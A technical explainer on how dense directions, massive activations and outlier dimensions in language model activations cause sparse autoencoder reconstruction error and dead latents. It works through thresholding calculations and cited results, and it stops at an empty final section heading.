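# Dense directions, massive activations and outlier dimensions as sources of sparse autoencoder error

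## What a sparse autoencoder rebuilds and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can inspect. It takes a vector from inside the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. If a direction corresponds to something nameable, such as a language, a topic or a point of syntax, its presence in the sum indicates that the model is representing that thing. The rebuilt vector always differs from the original, and this difference, called the SAE error, shrinks only slowly as dictionaries grow. One proposed reason is that part of the model's internal state is active on most or all tokens, while SAE training favours directions that are active on few.

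### Activations as sums of directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It holds a vector for each token, and every layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation has 768 coordinates in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Because layers only add to the sum, a direction that one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

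SAEs rest on a hypothesis about what an activation contains. Suppose the model keeps track of many properties of the text, called features, and gives each one a fixed direction w. If f is the strength of a feature on the current token, the activation is

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

When there are more features than coordinates, their directions must overlap, which is known as superposition. Reading along one direction then also picks up a share of every overlapping feature that is nonzero on the same token. Superposition still works if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most tokens, because interference is then rare and small, and a nonlinear readout can suppress most of it. A feature that is nonzero on every token, however, constantly interferes with the features whose directions overlap its own.

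### The equations and the three ways to enforce sparsity

Given an activation x, an SAE computes

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E and the encoder bias c turn the activation into a long list of numbers, one per dictionary entry. The function σ sets most of them to zero, which gives the list z. The decoder matrix D multiplies each nonzero number by its entry's direction and adds the results. A latent is one dictionary entry, with its row in E and its column in D. The autoencoder subtracts the vector b from the input before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so b is part of the reconstruction on every token but doesn't count as an active latent.

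Training minimises the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². With this objective alone, a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has coordinates can copy its input and learn nothing useful. Sparse autoencoders therefore also limit the number of active latents, and designs differ mainly in how they do this.

The original design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the values in z. The penalty pushes latents towards zero, but because it grows with their values, it also weakens the latents that should be active. Take one latent with a decoder vector of length 1 and a true strength a. Its loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent is too weak by λ/2 whenever it fires, an effect known as shrinkage. Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up would also reduce the penalty, without changing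 the reconstruction, so developers usually hold the decoder vectors at length 1, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK function, which keeps the k largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero. To check for shrinkage, they froze the set of active latents and searched for values that gave a better reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the originals in ReLU SAEs, but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs. A drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal.

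The remaining option is JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained with an L0 penalty. It gives each latent its own threshold θ and sets values below that threshold to zero, leaving those above it unchanged. The loss adds λ for every active latent, so large values are penalized no more than small ones. The number of active latents can differ from token to token. Because this number changes in steps, it provides no gradient for adjusting the thresholds. They therefore estimated how the average loss would respond to a shifted threshold, using the tokens on which a latent's value falls just above or below it.

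### Measuring the error

The error vector is e = x − x̂. Its size should be reported together with sparsity, because more active latents make reconstruction easier. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per token. A latent's density is the share of tokens on which it fires, and the densities of all the latents add up to L0, so a latent with a density of 0.4 adds 0.4 to L0. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that only a few were dense, with fewer than 0.06% (fewer than 80 latents) having a density above 0.1.

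The standard measure of error size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the mean activation. A score of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 is no better than answering μ every time. Two properties of this formula matter for components that are not sparse. The denominator subtracts μ, so a constant part of the activation adds nothing to it, although a failure to rebuild that part still adds to the numerator. And both halves are sums of squares, so the directions with the most variance dominate the result.

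The second property can make the score nearly useless. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the variance into the part along the first principal component, which is the single direction of greatest variance, and the part outside it. If w is the share of variance along that direction, then

FVU = w × (FVU along it) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside it)

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of variance along one direction, w, was about 0.999. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance because they rebuilt that direction almost exactly, but they left 33.0% of the variance outside it unexplained. Gao and colleagues had largely avoided this problem by scaling every activation to length 1 before training or measuring error, so that a few very long vectors could not dominate the average.

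Researchers also judge the error by its effect on the model. They replace x with x̂ at one layer and measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. Because raw increases are hard to interpret, many studies instead report the share of loss recovered relative to replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing the activation damages predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on this measure, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

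A direction can have high variance and no effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction of highest variance at one site made no functional difference after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### The constant in the scaling law

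The suspicion that something in activations resists sparse dictionaries goes back to a curve that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2024. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on models of the GPT-4 family, five sixths of the way through the network, and asked how the error falls with the number of latents n. At a fixed k the law has the form

L(n) = A·n^(−α) + B

The first term is a power law that falls towards zero as the dictionary grows, and the second is a constant. A, α and B all depend on k, and the law holds only while k is small compared with the number of coordinates. At k = 32, the published coefficients give an error of roughly 1.5·n^(−0.16) + 0.20, where 1 is the error of always predicting the mean. Going from 131,000 latents to 16.8 million would lower the error from about 0.42 to about 0.30, and the constant would make up two thirds of the remaining error. Allowing four times as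 many active latents (k = 128) lowers the constant only to about 0.18.

Gao and colleagues found that their scaling law for SAE error fit substantially worse without a constant term, which represents error that remains however many latents the SAE has. They had not expected to need one. Language model scaling laws include a constant because text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE receives the whole activation it has to rebuild. With enough latents, its dictionary could hold an entry close to every possible activation and rebuild each one with a single latent. They hypothesized, while saying they did not fully understand the matter, that activations consist of a spectrum of components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones improve more slowly as the number of latents, n, grows. At the extreme, part of the activation could be Gaussian noise. To see what that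 would look like, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise and found an exponent α of 0.04, against about 0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations. At those rates, a dictionary a thousand times larger removes about 83% of the error on real activations and about 24% of the error on noise. Over any range of sizes that is practical to train, a component that improves so slowly would be hard to distinguish from a constant.

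Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) introduced the link to density in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, where they paraphrased the conjecture as saying that activations have components with "denser structure" than SAE latents. They then split the error into a part that a linear map of the activation predicts and a remainder. But a dense component can still have simple structure. One or two latents could cover a single direction that varies on every token, whereas no small set of latents fits noise spread over hundreds of dimensions. The constant is therefore a reason to look at dense directions, but weak evidence that they cause the error.

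Engels and colleagues later found the constant at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with a value of 0.186, close to the GPT-4 figure. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, proposed a different origin: activations may lie on curved surfaces, which a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate. They trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The SAEs reconstructed the flat ones almost perfectly, and curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest dictionary size. In the Gemma 2 models, they could estimate a constant at only six layers, where it was higher for more curved activations, and they left open whether it would remain with an unlimited dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, add that under some conditions new latents accumulate on features the dictionary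 already covers, which would also slow the drop in error as dictionaries grow. Shi and colleagues consider the constant's origin unresolved and note that it is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone has trained, not a proven limit.

### Four components that are not sparse

"Dense structure" covers several things that share little except not being sparse. The offset is the mean activation. In some models a few coordinates dominate it, because their mean is far larger than their variation from token to token. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates, typically on the first token of a text. In most layers of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that first-token activations had more than ten times the norm of the others. Position signals encode a token's position in the text. A model may also use a direction for a graded property of the content that has a value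 at nearly every token, such as how repetitive the text has been so far.

| Component | Tokens on which it is present | Variation between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Offset in outlier dimensions | All | Almost none |
| Massive activations | A few, typically the first | Huge on those tokens, absent elsewhere |
| Position signals | All | Smooth change along the text |
| Other dense directions | Most | Changes with content |

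The literature uses the word "outlier" for both of the first two rows. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) study coordinates that have a large and nearly constant value on every input. They call these dimension-level outliers and distinguish them from token-level outliers, which belong to individual inputs. Delisle and Tan, however, use "outlier dimensions" to describe massive activations.

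Suppose one coordinate is close to 1,000 on every token, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes it an outlier dimension in Simon and colleagues' sense. Suppose another coordinate equals 1,000 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, as a massive activation might. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 32. Subtracting the mean activation removes nearly all of the outlier dimension but barely changes the massive activation.

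## What a sparsity penalty does to a direction that is always in use

Sparse autoencoders limit the number of active latents, and representing a direction that varies on every token repeatedly uses up part of that limit. A short calculation gives the size of the resulting error for one such direction, assuming that the encoder always outputs the best possible values, no other latent overlaps with the direction, and the direction's coefficient follows a normal distribution.

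### One direction under two penalties

Let w be a direction of length 1 and a its coefficient on the current token, so that the activation contains the vector a·w. If a is always close to 5, the decoder bias can supply 5w on every token without adding to L0. The latents then only have to reconstruct the variation around the mean. From here on, a stands for that variation, which averages zero and is negative about half the time.

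Latents take only positive values, so one latent with decoder vector w can represent only the tokens on which the coefficient a is positive. A second latent with decoder vector −w can represent the tokens on which a is negative. Trained autoencoders contain such antipodal pairs, which Gao and colleagues suspected were a symptom of failed optimisation. A single latent could also represent both signs if the decoder bias moved far enough along −w to make the remaining coefficient positive on every token, but that latent would then always be active.

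Write â for the amount of w in the reconstruction. With an L1 penalty, the loss from this direction on one token is

(a − â)² + λ|â|

This is the same loss that caused the shrinkage described earlier, except that a can now be positive or negative. The best encoder sets coefficients with absolute value below t = λ/2 to zero and moves the rest towards zero by t. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding.

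With an L0 penalty, the loss is

(a − â)² + λ·1[â ≠ 0]

where the last term equals λ if â is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Only two choices make sense. Setting â = a costs λ, and setting â = 0 costs a². The best encoder therefore keeps coefficients larger in size than t = √λ exactly as they are and drops the rest, which is hard thresholding. The cost on any token is whichever of a² and λ is smaller, so the pair never costs more than the single always-active latent, which costs λ every time.

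*AbsTopK* (2025) proves that the autoencoder activation functions ReLU and JumpReLU are soft and hard thresholding restricted to nonnegative values. It also proves that TopK solves the same type of sparsity-penalized problem, with a different penalty.

Now suppose that a has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold t is also 1. Under either rule the pair is active on 32% of tokens, so it adds 0.32 to L0. Hard thresholding leaves 20% of the direction's variance unexplained, all of it from tokens on which a is between −1 and 1. Soft thresholding leaves 52%, because it also makes an error of exactly 1 on every token where the pair is active. The outcome depends heavily on how strong the direction is compared with the threshold:

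| Standard deviation of a (t = 1) | Tokens on which the pair is active | Variance left by hard thresholding | Variance left by soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 3% | 19% |
| 1 | 32% | 20% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 74% | 92% |

At a standard deviation of 0.5, the direction is still in use on every token, but the autoencoder's latents for it are almost inactive. Someone looking only at latent densities would see two fairly sparse latents and could easily miss that the direction is dense.

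Thresholding causes much less error for a sparse feature than for a dense direction. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. A threshold of 1 falls between these two values, so hard thresholding reconstructs the feature perfectly, and soft thresholding leaves a squared error of one ninth of the feature's squared size. A normally distributed coefficient has no such gap, because its most common values are near zero, where thresholding removes them.

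### How much of the error is linear

The two rules also leave different kinds of error. Engels and colleagues split the error into a linearly predictable part and a remainder, and a dense direction can contribute to both. For a single direction, the split depends on how well a straight line through zero predicts the error a − â from a.

Under soft thresholding, the error equals a when a is between −t and t, and stays at −t or t outside that range. The error never decreases as a increases, and in the example with a standard deviation of 1, a linear function of a explains 90% of the error's variance. Under hard thresholding, the error also equals a between −t and t but is zero outside that range, and a linear function explains only 20% of its variance.

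With hard thresholding, the linearly predictable share of the error always equals the share of the direction's variance that the autoencoder leaves unexplained. At a standard deviation of 0.5, that share is 74%. If a direction is too weak to activate its latents, the error equals a and is entirely linear. Dense directions that an autoencoder has dropped should therefore leave a large linear error. Strong dense directions that it represents with a hard threshold leave little error, most of it nonlinear.

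### Shrinkage in trained autoencoders

The constant error from soft thresholding is the shrinkage that affects all L1-trained latents. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured it with a score, γ, that equals 1 if the reconstructed vectors have no systematic bias in length and falls below 1 if they are too short. On the neuron activations of a one-layer language model, ReLU autoencoders scored below 1, and the score fell further as the penalty increased. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B, an open model from EleutherAI.

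Gated SAEs reduce shrinkage by using one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their values, with the L1 penalty applied only to the first. They scored about 1 on γ, where 1 means no shrinkage, and at typical settings they needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs for comparable fidelity. Because γ is computed over whole reconstructions, it can show that shrinkage happens but not how much of it falls on dense directions.

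Scaling up the shrunken values after training helps less than hard thresholding, because a multiplier cannot undo the subtraction of a constant. In the example above, the best single multiplier, about 2.1, lowers the unexplained variance from 52% to 33%, while hard thresholding lowers it to 20% with the same latents active on the same tokens. The Gated SAE paper notes that the penalty may also have led the autoencoder to learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling does not correct.

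The single-direction calculation doesn't explain every difference between designs. In their later JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders tend to have more latents with a density above 0.1 than Gated ones. But hard and soft thresholding activate a pair on exactly the same tokens when their thresholds are equal. If the penalty causes this difference, it must do so through something the calculation leaves out.

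### Where the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is that the encoder is ideal. When decoder vectors overlap, the best value for one latent depends on the values of the others, and finding the best combination normally takes many rounds of adjustment. As *AbsTopK* points out, an SAE encoder performs only one such round, with learned weights and biases that partly make up for the missing ones. In their shrinkage test, Gao and colleagues recovered part of the resulting loss by recalculating the values of the active latents, which improved reconstruction noticeably even in TopK autoencoders. Choosing different latents might have improved it further.

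Overlap also adds noise to the encoder's reading of a, because other features contribute to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sparse feature whose encoder reading is high when the feature is present and low, but sometimes above zero, when it is absent. A ReLU then activates the latent by mistake on some tokens. Lowering the bias can prevent this, but it also shrinks the correct values. A JumpReLU threshold removes the mistakes without changing the larger values. For a dense direction, the same threshold cannot separate noise from small true coefficients, so it removes both. Overlap can also reduce the error, since latents for other features may supply some of the missing w.

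Assuming a normal distribution makes little difference to the error, provided that the coefficient is spread out smoothly. With a standard deviation and a threshold of 1, hard thresholding leaves 20% of the variance as error for a normal coefficient, 19% for a uniform one and 17% for one with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The pair's density varies more, at 32%, 42% and 24% respectively. If the coefficient is clustered, the error can depend heavily on the exact threshold. When a is always either 1.1 or −1.1, a threshold of 1 leaves no error, but a threshold of 1.2 leaves all of the variance as error. Gao and colleagues found a real example of clustering in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where a latent was active on about 30% of tokens but took values of around 14.7 on the first token and much smaller ones elsewhere. They suspected that the smaller values were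 only interference.

### Dense latents in a fixed budget

TopK autoencoders have no λ, and their threshold changes from token to token, so a dense direction may be kept on a token where few other features are strong and dropped on one where many are. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small. The two densest latents, which follow position in the text, were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Even so, they seemed to activate less than they should, and Gao and colleagues thought TopK was probably cutting off their lower values.

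When a dense latent is among the k selected, it takes a slot that a sparse latent could have used. If an autoencoder has k = 60 and 50 of its latents each have a density of 0.3, those 50 occupy an average of 15 slots per token and leave 45 for all the others. About 47 directions like the one in the worked example, each with an antipodal pair, would take up 15 slots too. Dense and sparse latents also compete in autoencoders with a penalty, because developers usually adjust λ to reach a chosen L0. If that L0 is 60 and dense latents account for 15 of it, λ has to be high enough to hold the rest to 45.

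Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how much error the loss of 15 slots would add. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents, it gives an error of about 0.378 at k = 60 and 0.396 at k = 45, so the loss would leave about another 2% of the variance unexplained. The estimate is rough because the law describes complete activations, including their dense parts. Fifty latents at a density of 0.3 is also a lot compared with the Gemma 2 9B dictionary mentioned earlier, in which fewer than 80 latents had a density above 0.1.

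The 15 slots are not wasted either. If decoder vectors are at right angles and have length 1, keeping the k largest values gives the lowest possible error for that dictionary, so a dense latent displaces a sparse one only on tokens where it removes more error. The error is still higher than it would be if the autoencoder could represent the dense directions without using any of its k slots, or if the activations did not contain those directions.

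Dense directions can raise the error in two ways. The threshold removes most of the variance in weak ones, while strong ones pass the threshold but leave fewer slots for sparse features. Loosening the sparsity constraint reduces both problems because it lowers the threshold and provides more slots.

### What happens when k is large

If the sparsity constraint is too loose, training no longer favors sparse features. An autoencoder could instead learn the directions along which activations vary most, much as principal component analysis does, and use them on most tokens. Gao and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, by measuring the average density of the 768 densest latents. Solutions with many dense latents began to appear at around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512.

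Thresholding helps explain why the change happens in that range. Suppose activations consisted of 768 independent normal coefficients of equal variance, with no sparse structure. A dictionary of 768 antipodal pairs could rebuild each activation by keeping its k largest coefficients. With k = 32, this would leave 75% of the variance unexplained, so it would be a poor strategy for any data with sparse structure. With k = 256 it would leave 18%, and with k = 512 only 2%. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes a dense solution even more competitive.

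Such a dictionary needs only 1,536 latents, and extra ones would add little. This fits another observation by Gao and colleagues, that at k = 512 the error depended much less on dictionary size and the scaling laws that held at lower k began to break down. The latents also became less useful. They did worse at identifying known properties of the text, and removing one changed the model's predictions for a wider range of tokens. A low reconstruction error at high k can thus come from dense latents that no longer separate the model's features.

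### What happens when L0 or the dictionary is too small

At the other extreme, an autoencoder with too few active latents can lower its error by blending features together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this on artificial data with a known dictionary. The smallest data set had five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. A second autoencoder started from the correct dictionary but was limited to an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative.

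A larger data set had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Every latent in the trained autoencoder was mixed. At an L0 of 18, some latents were still mixed, but many were correct.

The proof shows why the correct dictionary is unstable. Suppose latent i is active and feature j is present, but feature j's own latent was not selected. If the decoder vector of latent i tilts towards feature j by a small amount ε, it supplies part of the missing feature and reduces the squared error in proportion to ε. On inputs where the tilt does harm, it adds error in proportion to only ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error.

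The paper's experiments found no mixing when the two features were uncorrelated, although its proof requires only that they occur together. By the proof alone, a direction in use on every token would leak into every latent. The likely reason for the discrepancy is the decoder bias, which the proof leaves out. In the earlier paper *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned the more common feature without mixing in the other, which the decoder bias included at a strength of 0.2, its average value. Once the bias supplies a feature's average, mixing that feature into a latent can reduce the error further only if the feature is stronger or weaker than usual on the tokens where the latent is active.

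How much a dense direction leaks into the decoder vectors of other latents depends on its correlation with their features. Suppose a direction w tracks how repetitive the text is and is too weak to activate its own latents. Suppose also that a latent for list items has a typical value of 3, and that the coefficient of w averages 0.3 above its mean on the tokens where this latent is active. Tilting the latent's decoder vector by 0.3/3 = 0.1 towards w then supplies that average without increasing L0. Since w is in use wherever any latent is active, the same can happen to every latent whose feature is correlated with it. A dense direction unrelated to the content would cause no such tilt.

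This extension to dense directions is an inference. In the main experiments of both papers, features were present on at most about 40% of inputs and never had negative values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do consider a dense feature that has leaked into many latents, but they assume the leak and work out its consequences. If two latents contain the dense feature with weights γ₁ and γ₂, their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of γ₁γ₂ instead of zero. Such leakage would lower the error along w while making the sparse latents less accurate. This would make SAE error harder to trace to dense directions, because a small error along a dense direction doesn't prove that the autoencoder has represented it separately.

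A dictionary with too few latents has a similar effect, in which a latent takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. To measure it in Google's Gemma 2 2B, they added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones. A large movement suggests that the old latents had included parts of the missing features. Hedging was far more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained detectable at 65,536, the largest size they tested. A very low L0 made it somewhat worse in one type of autoencoder, but they considered this effect minor compared with that of dictionary size. A large dictionary will probably have latents for dense directions with a lot of variance, since representing them reduces the error so much. Hedging may instead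 cause these dense latents to absorb parts of correlated sparse features that the dictionary lacks.

To find a suitable L0 for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their artificial data. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this method suggested an L0 of about 200 to 250. Autoencoders in that range also did best on tests that classify text using a handful of latents. Most public autoencoders in their survey had an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, many of these apply too high a threshold to dense directions, and their sparse latents are more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that the measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, because its curve is sometimes almost flat over a wide range.

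There may not be one correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in the same layer seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that applying a single threshold to the whole dictionary made some latents active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent, performed much better at high L0.

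## Outlier dimensions and the constant offset

The calculation for a single direction assumed that the decoder bias supplies the mean, so the latents reconstruct only the variation around it. But the bias has to be learned, and when a few coordinates have very large means, this can take longer than the whole training run. Until then, the offset enters the encoder with every token, and at the start of training it can determine which latents fire at all.

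### From BERT and quantisation to autoencoders

Reports of coordinates with unusually large values go back at least to 2021, when Kovaleva and colleagues described outlier dimensions in BERT, a text encoder. Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between a language model's embeddings. Delisle and Tan compare this with the way one direction can dominate an SAE's reconstruction score.

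These coordinates became a practical problem with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at low precision to save memory. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so if the range must include one very large coordinate, few values are left to distinguish the small ones. In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values when a 6.7-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens, all in only six coordinates. The model's output depended heavily on them, so even tiny rounding errors there did a lot of damage.

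Dettmers and colleagues called a coordinate an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens. Under that definition, *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) reports no outlier dimensions in a set of 6-billion-parameter models, so models of this size do not always develop them. Most of the models had none even at a threshold of 4.2. Simon and colleagues say that earlier work, including *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), traced outliers to choices of optimiser and architecture but measured spikes on individual tokens rather than constant offsets.

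Outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur together. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes how, in GPT-2 Medium, the same coordinates hold outliers at every position, with the most extreme values on the first token. The paper argues that the outliers found at all positions are unrelated to models' attention to the first token, and that the two need separate remedies.

### Never active, always active or dependent on the input

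In Simon and colleagues' set-up, training starts with random encoder vectors of length 1 and biases of zero. A latent with encoder vector w then receives the value w·x, known as its pre-activation, which they split in two:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term, the shift, is the same for every token. The second, the signal, depends on the text.

If the coordinate that stays close to 1,000 in the earlier example belongs to an activation with 768 coordinates, each varying with a standard deviation of 1, a typical entry of a random encoder vector has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.036. The outlier dimension therefore contributes about 36 or −36 to the pre-activation, while the variation in all the coordinates together contributes about 1. A latent with an entry of 0.036 for the outlier dimension fires on every token, and one with −0.036 never fires. The text affects whether a latent fires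 only if this entry is within about 0.004 of zero, which is true of about 9% of latents.

What matters in general is the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. In the example γ is 36. It doesn't matter how many coordinates share the offset: one with a mean of 1,000 has the same effect as ten with a mean of 316.

The share of dead latents follows from γ in a few steps. Across random encoder vectors, the shift has a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Across tokens, a latent's signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Over N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C is the level that a normal variable exceeds once in N draws. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26, and it changes little with N, from 3.7 for ten thousand tokens to 4.8 for a million. If a latent's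 shift lies further below zero than the largest signal can lift it, the latent never fires. The number of coordinates cancels out, which leaves

share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z.

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent also has to rank among the k largest of n on at least one token. When γ is large, the ranking depends almost entirely on the shifts, so nearly the same k latents come out on top every time. The bar is the shift that only k of the n latents exceed. It lies t_k standard deviations above zero, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and the formula becomes

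share dead by TopK = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 5, C/γ is 0.85, which gives Φ(−0.85) = 20% for ReLU and Φ(1.57) = 94% for TopK. The TopK figure includes the latents that never rise above zero. Because shifts are as often positive as negative, a ReLU autoencoder also starts with as many always-active latents as dead ones:

| γ | ReLU: never active | ReLU: always active | ReLU: depends on the input | TopK: never active |
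|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 61% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 0% | 99.2% |

At γ = 1, by contrast, the ReLU formula gives one dead latent in 100,000.

### How well γ predicts dead latents

Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with untrained autoencoders on 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. They fitted no parameters to the data. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. On artificial activations, where they could set γ directly, the correlation was perfect. Changing γ through the mean had the same effect as changing it through the standard deviations, which supports the idea that the ratio itself causes latents to die.

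One layer of ESM3, a protein language model, and one layer of AlphaFold3, a protein structure predictor, come close to the table's second row. Both had a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents started dead in each. In some other layers of the protein models, the ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents because activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The largest signal in one ESM3 layer was typically 8 standard deviations above zero, instead of the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution, which is enough to activate some latents that the formula predicts to be dead.

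Simon and colleagues scaled all token activations to the same length before measuring γ, because a few very long activations inflate σ and make γ look too small. This scaling doesn't change which latents fire, since it multiplies all of a token's pre-activations by the same factor. In GPT-2, the correction raised γ by a factor of 2.5 in the median layer. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, uncorrected γ even correlated negatively with latent death.

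### Why training is slow to repair the damage

A latent that never fires receives no gradient, so it can revive only if something else changes. On artificial data, the latents that fired on every token first learned to rebuild the mean and then shrank, which opened up places in the top k for latents that had been positive but too small. At γ = 20, these revived within about 200,000 steps. Latents below zero on every token could revive only after the bias moved towards μ, and none of them did when Simon and colleagues froze the bias.

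The bias moves slowly because the latents learn the mean first. The gradient for an encoder weight contains the input as a factor, so it grows with the offset, while the gradient for the bias does not. Once the latents rebuild the mean, little error remains to push the bias. At γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when it was the only parameter being trained. When the latents were trained too, it reached only 87% after a million steps. At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

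Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the offset. The AlphaFold3 and ESM3 layers had the same γ, but their means had lengths of 80,000 and 500, respectively. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3.

Gao and colleagues had addressed dead latents with AuxK, an extra loss that trains them to reconstruct the remaining error. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly stopped more latents from falling below zero while the dominant ones shrank, and did not make the bias learn faster. This helped a lot at γ between 10 and 20 but much less at 30 or above.

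### Subtracting the mean

Initialising the bias to μ removes the shift, so every latent begins with a pre-activation centred on zero. This mean-centring adds no computation when the autoencoder runs, because the bias is already part of it. Without any auxiliary loss, it cut the share of initially dead latents from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. At the end of training on ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without centring, 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring.

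ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders benefited too, with some exceptions. On AlphaFold3 and the genome model Evo1, JumpReLU autoencoders with centring had no dead latents but lost sparsity, with an L0 above 640 instead of the target of 64.

The choice of centre can affect how many latents start dead. By default, Simon and colleagues used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. In 15 of the 19 models it hardly differed from the ordinary mean. In the other four, a few tokens with extremely long activations pulled the mean away from where most tokens lie. Subtracting such a distorted mean gives ordinary tokens an offset. In one layer of ModernBERT, a text encoder, 55% of latents started dead without centring, 89% after subtracting the mean and none after subtracting the geometric median.

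Centring was not enough for Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Four of its 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, so latents aligned with them were repeatedly selected among the top k. Early layers of four protein and vision models had a milder problem, with 21–26% of latents initially dead after centring. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, eliminated the remaining dead latents in every case. None of the affected models was a language model.

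### Does the offset raise reconstruction error?

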